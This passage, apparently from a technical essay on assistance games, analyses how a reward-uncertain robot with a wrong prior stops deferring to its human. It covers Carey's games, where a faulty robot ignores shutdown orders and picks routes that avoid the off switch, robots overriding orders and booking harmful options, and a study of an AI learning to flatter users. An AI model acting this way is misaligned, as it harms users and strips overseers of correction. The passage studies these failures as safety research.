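In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) model a human who gives a robot an order at each step. The robot treats the orders as evidence about her reward function, then decides whether to obey. Its autonomy advantage is the extra reward it expects to earn for her compared with following the order. The best robot chooses the action with the highest expected reward under its posterior, and its autonomy advantage is never negative (Theorem 1). This robot always obeys if and only if the human is perfectly rational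 (Theorem 3), so a robot that blindly obeys anyone else gives up some value.

The proof of Theorem 1 takes the expectation over reward functions drawn from the robot's own prior, so it has the same weakness as the theorem about deference. In the hotel booking example, where that assumption fails, Robbie calculates an advantage of 1.55 from not asking, but Harriet loses 3.05. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that a robot's models of human preferences and behaviour will almost certainly be wrong, and that the autonomy advantage "can easily become the rebellion regret". They think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

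Neth accepts that a robot can be rational to ignore Harriet, and that this looks fine from the outside if the robot's prior is reasonable. If the prior is strange, the same reasoning can look terrible. A robot that always deferred would spare its designer from having to specify the correct reward function. But if deference depends on the prior, the designer has to specify the correct prior instead, which Neth presumes is equally hard.

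"Equally hard" seems too strong for any one decision, because the robot only has to be on the correct side of a threshold. With an error rate of 5 per cent and a uniform belief 100 units wide, Robbie asks whenever the lower end of the range is between about −81 and −19. The true lower end in the earlier example was −30, so Robbie would still have asked if the designer had put it at −20.

The margin offers only limited reassurance, because the designer still has to be roughly right about how likely and how severe the bad outcomes are. If L is too small, the agent won't defer. Severe outcomes are usually rare, so there is little evidence about them. A general assistant would also use the same prior for a huge number of decisions, each with its own threshold. Neth responds to the suggestion that failures to defer would be very rare by arguing that people often send misleading signals about what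 they want and that a single failure could be irreversible.

### Refusing to defer with a correct prior

An agent can refuse to defer even when its prior is correct. This can happen in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, where the human and the AI share a correct prior, the human is rational and the AI loses nothing by asking, but each may know something the other doesn't.

The paper's main example is about deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code for deleting the files, which is either legacy code written for version 1.0 or modern code written for version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has the following values.

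| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the human does best by refusing on version 1.0, where the code might crash her computer, and approving on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The average then rises to 7/4, and no other pair of strategies does as well.

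Her answers explain the difference. For modern code they are right on both versions. For legacy code they are wrong on both, because she refuses it on version 1.0, where it would work, and approves it on version 2.0, where it fails. She makes no mistake given what she knows, but for the AI's purposes her error rate on legacy code is 100 per cent. While she answers this way, no probabilities for the two versions would make waiting the AI's best choice for legacy code, so a designer who saw it run the code without asking could not make it defer by adjusting its prior.

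*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* proves that the AI can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, as in the original off-switch game. If the human knows nothing relevant that the AI doesn't, the AI never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In one variant, the AI has one of two types of code to run, and the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI does best to always defer, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the full number, the AI does best to run one of the two types of code without asking, and the average payoff rises to 4/3.

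These refusals to defer benefit the human according to the model's payoff function. In *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*, an earlier version of the paper, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) argue that this function may not capture everything she cares about, so an AI that avoids shutdown to maximise it could still be doing something she would object to. They leave the case in which the human and the AI start from different priors to future work.

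## When the true reward function is left out

Bayes' rule moves probability between the candidate reward functions that a prior already contains. If A and B are two of them, each observation x multiplies the odds of A against B by P(x | A) / P(x | B). An omitted reward function starts with odds of zero against every candidate, so its odds stay at zero whatever the agent observes.

The agent also has no way to conclude that all its candidates are wrong. When an action is improbable under every candidate, P(action) in Bayes' rule is small too, and dividing by it makes the candidates' probabilities sum to one again. Evidence can therefore only shift probability among the wrong candidates.

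### The closest wrong candidate

With independent observations, the winner is the candidate whose predictions are closest to the truth in relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let p(x) be the true probability of an observation x, and q(x) the probability that a candidate gives it. The relative entropy is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) × ln( p(x) / q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible observations. It is zero if the candidate's predictions are exactly right and positive otherwise. On average, each observation adds D(p‖q of B) − D(p‖q of A) to the logarithm of the odds of A against B. If A is closer to the truth, its odds therefore grow exponentially, and the prior odds affect only how long this takes. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to the closest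 candidates. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a version for much larger sets of candidates.

Suppose Robbie assigns probability 1/2 to each of two candidate reward functions for Harriet. In one she is thrifty, and in the other she is sociable. The real Harriet is a light sleeper who doesn't care about price, and neither candidate takes noise into account. On each trip she chooses between a cheap hotel on a quiet street and an expensive one on a lively square. A thrifty person would choose the cheap hotel 80 per cent of the time, and a sociable person 20 per cent. Harriet chooses it 90 per cent of the time because it is quiet.

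The thrifty candidate's relative entropy is about 0.04 and the sociable candidate's is about 1.15, so Robbie comes to favor the thrifty one. Each cheap booking multiplies that candidate's odds by 4 and each expensive one divides them by 4. After ten trips, nine of them to the cheap hotel, the odds are 4⁸, or 65,536 to one, and Robbie is practically certain that the thrifty candidate is true, although it is false.

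This certainty also makes Robbie less likely to defer to Harriet. Suppose a cheap, noisy hotel opens beside a railway line, far from everything. It is worth 20 to a thrifty person, −30 to a sociable one and −60 to Harriet. Before the ten trips, Robbie would have expected −5 from booking it. Asking would have been worth 5, even if one in five of Harriet's answers were wrong, so Robbie would have asked. After the ten trips, it expects almost exactly 20, and L, the expected loss from the bad cases, has shrunk to about 0.0005. Robbie would now ask only if it thought fewer than one answer in 44,000 was wrong, so it books the room without asking and Harriet gets −60.

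If she objects anyway, the odds fall by a factor of four, to 16,384. She would have to refuse eight times before Robbie dropped the plan. A few more refusals would convince it that she is sociable, and it would start recommending the square.

Robbie settled on the thrifty candidate because the cheap hotels it saw the human choose happened to be quiet. Relative entropy measures how well a candidate predicts the choices that the agent has observed. A candidate can predict those choices well and still lead to large losses for the human when the agent acts on it somewhere new. Observing more trips of the same kind would only make Robbie more confident in the thrifty candidate.

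### Certainty without a good fit

An agent can even become more certain while its best candidate fits worse and worse. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) shows this with a long run of identical signals. Similarly, if Harriet took the cheap hotel fifty times in a row, the thrifty candidate would give that record a probability of 0.8⁵⁰, about one in 70,000. The sociable candidate would give it a far lower probability, so each trip would still make Robbie surer that she is thrifty. Even though she never took the expensive hotel, Robbie would keep predicting that she will take it one time in five.

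If two candidates are equally far from the truth, the agent can become certain of either. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) discusses an agent that thinks a coin lands heads either 20 or 80 per cent of the time. Suppose the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds of the second candidate by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. In 100 tosses, it is common to get ten more heads than tails, or ten more tails than heads, which gives odds of about a million to one in favour of one candidate. Later tosses can reverse those odds. Berk's paper gives an example where the posterior never settles into any fixed distribution over the closest candidates.

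Ties between explanations that fit the data equally well are broken differently when the candidates form a continuum. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) shows that a smooth prior with positive density everywhere then tends to favour explanations that need fewer exact coincidences. In one example, a worker with a stalled career may have no ability, or she may have ability that bad circumstances exactly cancel. Both explanations fit perfectly, but her belief concentrates on the first. The data would look the same if the second were true, so her belief can concentrate on a false explanation even when the prior includes the true one.

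### When the agent's own actions shape the data

These results assume that the agent watches a fixed source, but a robot that books hotels sees only Harriet's reactions to the hotels it books. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, in its 2026 revision, analyzes an agent with two actions and two candidates that uses Thompson sampling. At each step, the agent draws one candidate at random from the posterior and acts on it.

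Suppose Robbie can book a hotel on the square or one in the suburbs, and Harriet rates each stay with some random noise. The "city" candidate predicts average ratings of 8 for the square and 4 for the suburbs, and the "suburb" candidate predicts 3 and 6. If the noise is normal with the same spread throughout, the closer candidate for a given hotel is the one whose predicted average is nearer to the true average.

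| True averages (square, suburbs) | Robbie's beliefs in the long run | Average loss per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 | Settle on the city candidate | 0 |
| 6 and 9 | Settle on either candidate, depending on early luck | 3 or 0 |
| 5 and 2 | Never settle | 3 times the share of trips to the suburbs |

In the second row, the true rating for the square is 6, which is nearer to 8 than to 3, so Harriet's ratings support the city candidate whenever Robbie acts on it. Stays in the suburbs likewise support the suburb candidate. Robbie eventually sticks to one hotel, and if it is the one on the square, Harriet loses 3 on every trip while her ratings keep confirming Robbie's belief.

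In the third row, each candidate fails at the hotel it recommends. After a run of nights on the square, Robbie favours the suburbs, and after a run in the suburbs, it favours the square, so it alternates indefinitely. The paper applies the same analysis to a firm learning about demand. A firm that overestimates how strongly customers react to prices may settle permanently on the wrong price, and one that underestimates this reaction may alternate between two prices forever.

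Economists call a self-sustaining outcome like the one in the second row a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The agent's action is the best one given its belief, and its belief is the closest available fit to the data that the action produces. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies this idea to an AI system that learns whether to flatter its users or be honest with them. With a correct model, honesty is the only equilibrium whenever it is rewarded more often than flattery. With the wrong model that the paper studies, honesty is the only equilibrium if it is rewarded more than half the time and flattery less than half. If honesty is rewarded 80 per cent of the time and flattery 60 per cent, an agent with the correct model ends up honest, but an agent with the wrong model is not guaranteed to.

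### The premise that omission removes

Milli and colleagues have a short proof of their Theorem 1, that a robot acting on its posterior mean never does worse, in expectation, than one that obeys every order. Each action a has a list of features φ(a), and the reward is θ · φ(a), where θ is the list of weights that the human puts on those features. After a history h of orders, the expected reward of an action is E[θ | h] · φ(a). The robot takes the action a* that makes this largest. The human's latest order, o, is one of the actions available, so

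E[θ | h] · φ(a*) ≥ E[θ | h] · φ(o).

The inequality holds after every history and therefore also on average.

This algebra works for any prior, but the human receives the true θ times φ(a*). The inequality applies to what she receives only if E[θ | h] is the real average of θ among people who would have given those orders, which is true if the prior matches the distribution that people's weights come from. In the railway example, obeying Harriet's refusal is worth 0. Robbie expects to gain almost 20 by booking anyway, but Harriet loses 60.

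Giving the true reward function too little prior weight also breaks this premise, but evidence can then correct the error. In proving a later theorem, Milli and colleagues use the fact that the posterior mean converges to the true θ if the prior puts positive weight on it. Leaving the true θ out of the prior also removes this guarantee of convergence. The posterior settles on the closest wrong candidate, and the robot can continue to do worse by disobeying for as long as it runs.

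### Carey's shutdown games

A robot of this kind can ignore an off switch. In Carey's sign-error game, one robot in ten values the risky action at 2 + 52θ instead of 2 − 52θ. Carey then adds a shutdown button, which lets the human order the robot to shut down at a point after it has started on the risky path. Shutting down has a value of 0.

The button has no effect on the faulty robot. In the 5 per cent of games where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the human orders it to stop, but it carries on and she gets −50, which lowers the average by 2.5, as before. In the other games, she can get at most 2 when θ is 0 (half of all games) and 1 from the safe action when θ is 1 and the robot works properly (45 per cent). These games add at most 1.45 to the average, so it is at most −1.05 whatever she does, and she would be better off without the robot.

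The robot's human model explains why it ignores the order. Carey's robot assumes that the human gives the best order with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one at random, with ε below 0.01. Take ε as 0.01 and suppose that only two orders are possible, to continue or to shut down. The faulty robot thinks that continuing is worth 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1. Shutdown, at 0, looks like a mistake in both cases, so the order has a probability of 0.005 in both. By Bayes' rule,

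P(θ = 1 | order) = (0.005 × 0.5) / (0.005 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 0.5) = 0.5.

The order is very surprising, but equally so under each candidate reward function, so the robot doesn't change the probability it assigns to any of them. It still expects 28 from continuing and treats the order as a slip. A second order would also have no effect.

The sign error has the same effect as leaving θ = 1 out of the prior. Under the correct formula, 2 − 52θ, the values 2 and 54 correspond to θ = 0 and θ = −1, so the faulty robot behaves exactly like one with the right formula and a prior of 1/2 on 0, 1/2 on −1 and zero on 1. Carey notes that an erroneous prior would produce the same problems. When θ is really 0, the true reward function is on the robot's list and the robot does no harm. A prior weight of 1 per cent on θ = 1 would have been enough to make the button work, because the shutdown order would then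 have raised that weight to about 67 per cent and given continuing an expected value of about −24.

Carey tries several patches that leave the faulty reward function in place. The simplest is to hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order. The human can then order the safe action first and shutdown second. This gets her 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the point where the button works, it takes it, because it thinks a human who makes occasional mistakes might shut it down, and the average is negative again.

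If the robot gets a large reward for shutting down, even a sound robot shuts down and the human gets nothing. Carey also tries giving the robot exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the button reduces the robot's reward even slightly. If the robot can gain slightly by avoiding the button, for instance by reusing its parts, it does so and the game again has a negative value. Carey prefers a small, separately verified shutdown module.

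Carey agrees that the off-switch theorems apply if the prior and the reward function contain no errors, so an assistance game with a better-chosen prior could in principle avoid these problems. But an off switch is meant for cases where something has gone wrong, and a designer who could rule out every such error would have much less need of one.

### Orders that no candidate can justify

The shutdown order in Carey's game is what Milli and colleagues call a dominated order, meaning one that isn't the best action under any candidate θ. They prove in their Lemma 1 that a robot acting on an estimate of θ never carries out a dominated order, because it always takes the best action under that estimate.

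They illustrate it with three actions whose features are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose the actions are booking three hotels, and the features are comfort and closeness to the centre. The third hotel is best if Harriet likes the two features on balance, and the first is best if she dislikes them on balance. If her weights on the two features cancel out, all three hotels tie, so no weights make the middle hotel the single best choice. Harriet orders the middle hotel because it is the only quiet one, but Robbie doesn't book it because quietness isn't one of the features.

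Repeating the order doesn't help much. Under the usual model of a noisily rational person, the probability that she orders the middle hotel is highest when all three hotels are worth the same to her, and even then it is only 1/3. The more often she insists, the closer Robbie comes to concluding that she doesn't care which hotel she gets.

The number of features affects how many orders a robot can interpret as best under some set of weights. With one feature and ten actions whose scores all differ, only the actions with the highest and lowest scores can be best, so at least eight of the ten possible orders are dominated. With nine or more features and ten actions in general position, every action is best under some set of weights, so no order is dominated.

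Milli and colleagues simulated robots with the wrong number of features. At each step, a noisily rational human with β = 2 ordered the robot to take one of 10 actions. The human cared about 10 features, and both her weights and the features of each action were drawn at random from normal distributions. Some robots saw only some of these features, and others saw extra features that made no difference to the human.

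Robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and some earned less than a robot that simply obeyed every order. Robots with surplus features were more obedient than a robot with the right list, but they still earned more than blind obedience would have, and in the long run their advantage over it reached the maximum possible. This difference makes sense because a list with surplus features can still represent the true reward function by giving those features zero weight, whereas a list with missing features rules it out.

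These robots used the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the θ that makes the human's orders most probable. That estimate uses a set of allowed values but no prior weights, so the losses come only from leaving out the true θ, not from giving it too little weight. The artificial setting limits the result, because the simulated features were independent of one another, whereas real ones often go together, as low prices and quiet streets did for Harriet. When features go together, a robot may do well without the missing one until it meets a case that has one feature but not the other.

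Milli and colleagues recommend including too many features rather than too few, and they propose a test for missing ones. But extra features help only if they include the one that matters. A hundred extra features describing the decor, for example, would not have helped Robbie account for noise.

### Why a missing feature can cost more than a wrong weight

Suppose Harriet has a budget of 100 to divide between comfort and quiet, and her reward is ln(comfort) + ln(quiet). Because of the logarithms, each extra unit of either is worth less to her the more of it she has. Robbie spends the money to maximise ln(comfort) + w × ln(quiet), where the correct value of w is 1.

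| Weight w on quiet | Spent on comfort | Spent on quiet | Harriet's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 90.9 | 9.1 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 99.0 | 1.0 | 3.24 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | Unlimited |

Halving the amount of quiet lowers her reward by about 0.69, and getting the weight wrong by half lowers it by much less. Any positive weight keeps her loss finite, because the last bit of quiet is worth so much that even a robot that undervalues it will leave her some. With a weight of zero, Robbie has no reason to leave her any.

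In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version. In their model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot's reward function covers only some of the attributes.

They prove (Theorem 1) that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its reward function ends up at its minimum. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute it values, so the state would not be final.

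An attribute's minimum may be tolerable, so Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit, meaning that optimisation eventually pushes the human's utility below any given level. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad (formally, the feasible states above any given utility form a closed and bounded set). Under some technical assumptions, this holds, for example, when the benefit of raising an attribute further, relative to the resources it takes, shrinks towards zero. The second condition is that some missing attribute can fall far enough.

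Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and content diversity are harder, and well-being is the hardest. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the reward function. The system starts from a random or chronological feed, in which diversity and well-being are high. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it began. The same thing eventually happens whichever two of the four attributes the designers include.

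The robot in this model has one fixed reward function, but the argument extends to a reward-uncertain agent if all its candidate reward functions leave out the same attribute. Once such an agent has nothing more to learn, it acts on the average of its candidates, which also leaves out that attribute. For example, if the candidates differ only in how they weigh comfort against price, the agent won't protect Harriet from noise, however many candidates it has.

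The loss depends on how far the missing attribute can fall and on how hard the robot optimises. If every hotel that Robbie can book is fairly quiet, Harriet loses little by its ignorance. But a slightly wrong weight can also cause a large loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent receives a large reward M for reaching its goal but then has to spend a long time in an ordinary state. If its reward function also gives a small reward for being at a stepping stone on the way, the agent can average M/20 per step by staying there, more than it would by going on to the goal. So it never reaches the goal, and the small error at each step adds up over a long run.

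Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. In the first, the robot keeps every attribute missing from its reward function exactly where it was, so any gain on that function is a real gain for the human. But the robot must then hold constant many things that nobody has listed for it. In the second, the human keeps revising the reward function to cover whatever she cares about most at the time. She is then sure to gain, at least until her priorities even out, if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for her to keep up. This remedy also requires a robot that lets her revise its reward function, whereas Carey's faulty robot would treat the revision as another slip.

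## When the true reward function has too little weight

In Carey's shutdown game, a prior weight of 1 per cent on the true value of θ was enough to make the off switch work. Suppose the weight had been one in a million. The human orders a shutdown with probability 0.995 if continuing is harmful and, by mistake, with probability 0.005 if it is not, a ratio of 199 to 1. If the robot treats mistakes in repeated orders as independent, the first order raises the probability of the true value to about 0.02 per cent, the second to about 4 per cent and the third to about 89 per cent. The robot stops once that probability passes 36 per cent, so it ignores the first two orders and obeys the third, whereas a robot whose prior left out the true value would ignore every order.

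Underweighting the true reward function is therefore a much milder error than omitting it if the human has time to repeat her order. If the harm comes right after the first order, a robot that underweights the true reward function does the same damage as one that omits it.

### The grain of truth

A prior contains a "grain of truth" if it gives the truth any positive weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) credits this condition to a 1993 paper by Kalai and Lehrer. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) applies it to agents that learn to predict one another.

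Giving the true reward function nonzero prior weight is important because enough observations will then overcome the initial odds against it, however long. The true function generates the data, so on average each observation raises its log odds against any rival that predicts differently.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the posterior probability of the truth converges to 1, with probability 1, if three conditions hold. The agent's list of candidates is finite or countable and includes the truth with positive weight. No two candidates give the same probabilities to everything the agent might observe. The observations are independent draws from the true source.

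Each of a reward-uncertain agent's candidates in this theorem must predict data, so it consists of a reward function and a human model. The theorem requires positive weight on the right reward function paired with the right human model. It also excludes reward functions that lead to identical behaviour, since no amount of data can separate them. It doesn't cover a continuous range of candidates, where each exact value has probability zero and convergence needs further conditions.

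Bengio and colleagues prove something weaker for data that aren't independent, such as observations that depend on the agent's earlier actions. For any number δ between 0 and 1, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the posterior weight of the truth never falls below δ times its prior weight. If the truth starts at 1 per cent, for example, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that it never falls below 0.1 per cent. So the agent is unlikely to lose the truth altogether, but it may never become confident of it. (They use this result to bound the risk of harm, though one form of the bound divides by the truth's prior weight.)

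### How long recovery takes

Let R* be the true reward function, and let D be a rival's relative entropy, which measures how far its predictions are from the truth. The relative entropy of R* itself is zero, so the log odds of R* against the rival start at the log prior odds and rise by D per observation on average. They reach zero, which means even odds, after about

n = ln(prior odds against R*) / D

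observations. With natural logarithms, the unit of D is the nat.

Suppose Harriet is a light sleeper, but Robbie starts with odds of a million to one in favour of a rival candidate in which she likes lively places. On each trip she chooses between a quiet hotel and a lively one. A light sleeper would choose the quiet one about 61 per cent of the time, and someone who likes lively places about 39 per cent, so D is about 0.1 nats. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so Robbie needs about 138 trips to reach even odds. At one trip a month, that takes eleven and a half years.

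| Trips observed | Odds that Harriet is a light sleeper, at the average pace |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 1 to 368,000 |
| 50 | 1 to 6,700 |
| 100 | 1 to 45 |
| 138 | about even |
| 184 | 98 to 1 |

The number of trips depends on the prior weight only through its logarithm. If the prior odds were one in a trillion, Robbie would need 276 trips, just twice as many. The strength of the evidence matters more, because halving D also doubles the number of trips.

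Individual runs vary a good deal around these averages. If the evidence came from ratings with normally distributed noise and the same D, the log odds after 138 observations would have a standard deviation of about 5.3. In about one run in six, the odds against the true reward function would still be 190 to 1 or worse.

### An irreversible decision at step 10

Suppose that after ten trips Robbie can buy Harriet a flat above a nightclub, and that she could never sell the flat or move out. The flat is worth 100 to someone who likes lively places and −100,000 to a light sleeper. Robbie's estimate of the probability that she is a light sleeper has risen only to 1 in 368,000, so Robbie calculates an expected value of about 99.7 and prefers to buy.

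Robbie has little reason to ask Harriet before buying the flat above the nightclub. The expected loss from the bad cases, L, is about 0.27, so Robbie asks only if it thinks her answers are wrong less than 0.27 per cent of the time or, if they are perfectly reliable, only if the loss to her from being asked is less than 0.27. Robbie buys the flat. After about 184 trips it is 99 per cent sure that Harriet can't stand the place, but she still lives in the flat, even though the convergence theorem holds throughout.

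The weight that would have protected her depends on the stakes and the timing. At the average pace of learning, a Robbie that can't ask turns the flat down if

prior odds × exp(n × D) > gain / harm,

where n is the number of observations before the decision, the gain is the 100 and the harm is the 100,000. With n at 10 and D at 0.1, the prior odds have to be better than about 1 in 2,700. If the offer came before the first trip, they would have to be better than 1 in 1,000. If it came after 100 trips, 1 in 22 million would be enough, so Robbie's one in a million would have protected her.

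*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that nearly all learning theory avoids this problem by assuming an agent can recover from any error. The paper gives an example called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good result here, because the agent can find out only by taking an action it can't undo.

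Under some theorems about long-run success, even the agent in Hell counts as successful. Its actions are compared only with the best ones available from its current situation, and in Hell every action is equally good. By that standard, Robbie does perfectly well if it books the right hotels for Harriet after buying the flat.

A low average chance of catastrophe per step can also add up to many catastrophes. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that standard bounds make the average chance per step go to zero, which is weaker than making the total chance go to zero. If the average chance over T steps is 1/√T, then over 10,000 steps it is 1 per cent, which gives 100 expected catastrophes. Both papers propose that the agent ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations, so that it doesn't have to try the dangerous action itself.

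### What a wrong prior costs over a short run

Simchowitz and colleagues study short runs. Their example is a news site that has only a few chances to recommend articles before a new reader leaves. The grain-of-truth argument is of little use for such a site, because the reader is gone before the evidence can correct the prior.

Their bound on the cost of a wrong prior, 2 × H² × TV × B over H steps, applies to Thompson sampling, where the agent acts at each step on one candidate drawn from its posterior. (B is the range of rewards and TV the distance between the wrong prior and the right one.)

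The proof shows why H appears twice. It compares two copies of the agent serving the same person, one with each prior, and matches their random draws so that they act alike as often as possible. Given the same history, the chance that they choose different actions is at most the TV distance between their posteriors. Averaged over histories, this distance is at most twice the distance between their priors, so the chance that the copies ever act differently over H steps is at most 2 × H × TV. Once they have acted differently, their rewards can differ by at most B per step, or H × B in total. Multiplying these two limits gives the bound.

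Simchowitz and colleagues say the loss degrades gracefully because it shrinks in proportion to the error in the prior. Cutting a candidate's weight from 0.1 per cent to zero changes TV by as much as cutting it from 1.1 per cent to 1 per cent, so the bound is the same for omitting a candidate as for underweighting it by the same amount. The bound also doesn't depend on the number of actions. Other ways of choosing actions can be far more sensitive to the prior. For example, an agent might always take a certain action if its prior gives that action any chance of being best, and a tiny change to the prior could then change everything it does.

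They also prove that the bound can't be much tighter in general. In their example, one of many ordinary actions gives a reward of nearly 1 and the others give almost nothing. A special action has a small probability ε of giving exactly 1. Otherwise it gives almost nothing, but the exact amount reveals which ordinary action is the good one. An agent with the right prior tries the special action with probability about ε at each step, because it might be the best. It usually gets almost nothing on that step, but it then knows which ordinary action is good and gets nearly 1 on every later step. The wrong prior leaves out the possibility that the special action is best, so an agent with that prior never tries it and has to keep guessing among the ordinary ones.

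The difference in total reward is about ε × H² / 2, a quarter of the upper bound. With ε = 0.0001 and H = 100 steps, the difference is about 0.5 and the upper bound is 2. The example is admittedly contrived, but it shows that an unlikely possibility can be worth including because of the information it leads the agent to collect.

The bound stops being useful quite early. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no agent can lose more than H in total, and the bound reaches H when H is 1/(2 × TV). When the prior left out one customer in a hundred, TV was 0.01, so the bound guaranteed nothing over fifty steps.

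The bound is even weaker for a single person. If the person has one fixed reward function, the right prior puts all its weight on that function. An agent that gives it weight w therefore has a prior at TV distance 1 − w from the right one. The bound is informative over H steps only if w is greater than 1 − 1/(2H), which is 95 per cent for ten steps and 99.5 per cent for a hundred. A designer that confident in one reward function would have little need for a reward-uncertain agent. The theorem is useful for a firm with many customers and a nearly correct idea of how they differ, but it provides no useful guarantee for an agent that gives little weight to its user's true reward function.

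### When the agent has to act on a candidate to test it

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, study a fixed truth with prior weight p. With two actions and two candidates, and provided that no single observation is too decisive, they prove that the total loss over T steps, compared with always taking the best action, is at most of order √(T/p). They also give a case where the loss is that large when p is small and T is at least 1/p. Cutting the weight of the truth a hundredfold can thus raise the loss about tenfold. The average loss per step still shrinks toward zero, but it becomes small only after many more than 1/p steps.

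Their hard case has one familiar action, which pays off half the time under both candidates. The other action pays off slightly more than half the time under the true candidate and slightly less under its rival. Only this second action gives any information, and the agent takes it only when it draws the true candidate from its posterior. If the true candidate has a weight of one in a million, the agent waits a million steps on average before its first informative observation, whereas the Robbie that watched Harriet choose hotels got one on every trip. A small weight therefore delays learning much more when the agent must act on an unlikely candidate to test it.

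*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives an example with safe actions that give a reward of 1/2 and risky ones that sometimes give 3/4. The agent's prior assigns so little probability to a good risky action that its chance of ever trying one over T steps is only on the order of 1/T. If a good one exists, the agent misses out on about 1/4 in reward on nearly every step.

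Thompson sampling occasionally acts on unlikely candidates, but an agent that maximises expected reward may never do so. Suppose Robbie always books the same hotel, which is worth 10 to Harriet on every trip, and can learn only from her stays. If the true reward function is right, a new hotel would be worth 20 every time. If the rival is right, a single night there would put her off travelling for good, so every later trip would be worth 0. If the true reward function has a weight of 40 per cent, trying the new hotel is worth at most 0.4 × 20 = 8 per trip on average, which is less than 10, so Robbie keeps booking the old one. Both candidates predict the same reaction to the old hotel, so the weights never change.

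This is a small version of a theorem by Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Their agent, AIXI, gives positive weight to every computable environment, so it never rules out the true one if that is computable. For any computable policy, they build a "dogmatic prior" that puts most of its weight on an environment where departing from the policy means zero reward forever. AIXI then follows the policy for as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so, and never learns that departing wouldn't have this consequence.

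Leike and Hutter deliberately chose a perverse prior, and a reward-uncertain agent usually has other evidence, because it can watch the human or ask her. But their theorem shows that positive weight isn't enough when the agent controls what it observes. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein likewise note that agents which maximise expected reward may fail to act optimally even in the long run, and they show that agents based on Thompson sampling do better because they experiment. But a Thompson-sampling Robbie would have a 40 per cent chance of booking the new hotel on the next trip, and if the rival were true, Harriet would never travel again.

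### When a small weight acts like none

Enough informative and reversible trials will correct a prior that gives the true reward function too little weight, but not one that leaves it out. Over a short run, the agent may act the same way in both cases. In the flat example, Robbie buys whether the weight is one in a million or zero.

Omitting the true reward function can do less harm than giving it too little weight, if the list includes a very similar one. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports simulations in which an algorithm infers a person's attitude to risk from a series of choices. In one simulation, the true attitude combined three measures of risk and was missing from the list. The posterior probability of a very similar combination, with the same three weights but two slightly different cut-offs,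 went to 1. An agent that acts on this similar combination may well serve the person better, at least for a long time, than an agent that gives the true attitude a prior probability of one in a million and puts nearly all the weight on something quite different.

When evidence is weak, a small weight takes longer to have any effect. In another of these simulations, the person chose the better option only 60 per cent of the time, and the algorithm had roughly identified the right attitude after about 100 rounds. If two candidates always disagree about which option is better, choices that are right 60 per cent of the time supply about 0.08 nats of evidence each, so overcoming odds of a million to one takes about 170 choices. If the choices are right only 51 per cent of the time, about 17,000 are needed. A noisily rational person chooses almost at random when her options are nearly equal in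 value, so an agent that sees only such choices learns very slowly.

Most observations may also be irrelevant to the question. If every hotel on offer is quiet, a light sleeper and someone who likes lively places choose the same way, and D is zero. If only one trip in a hundred involves a choice about noise, the agent needs 13,800 trips instead of 138. A firm could instead estimate its prior from earlier customers, as Simchowitz and colleagues propose. But if one customer in 10,000 has a particular reward function, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of the first 1,000 customers has it.

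The situation may be new as well as rare. Suppose Harriet would never forgive anyone for reading her late husband's letters. Years of hotel bookings provide no evidence about this, so when Robbie first offers to sort through the attic, that possibility still has whatever weight the designer gave it.

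## When human behaviour cannot correct the prior

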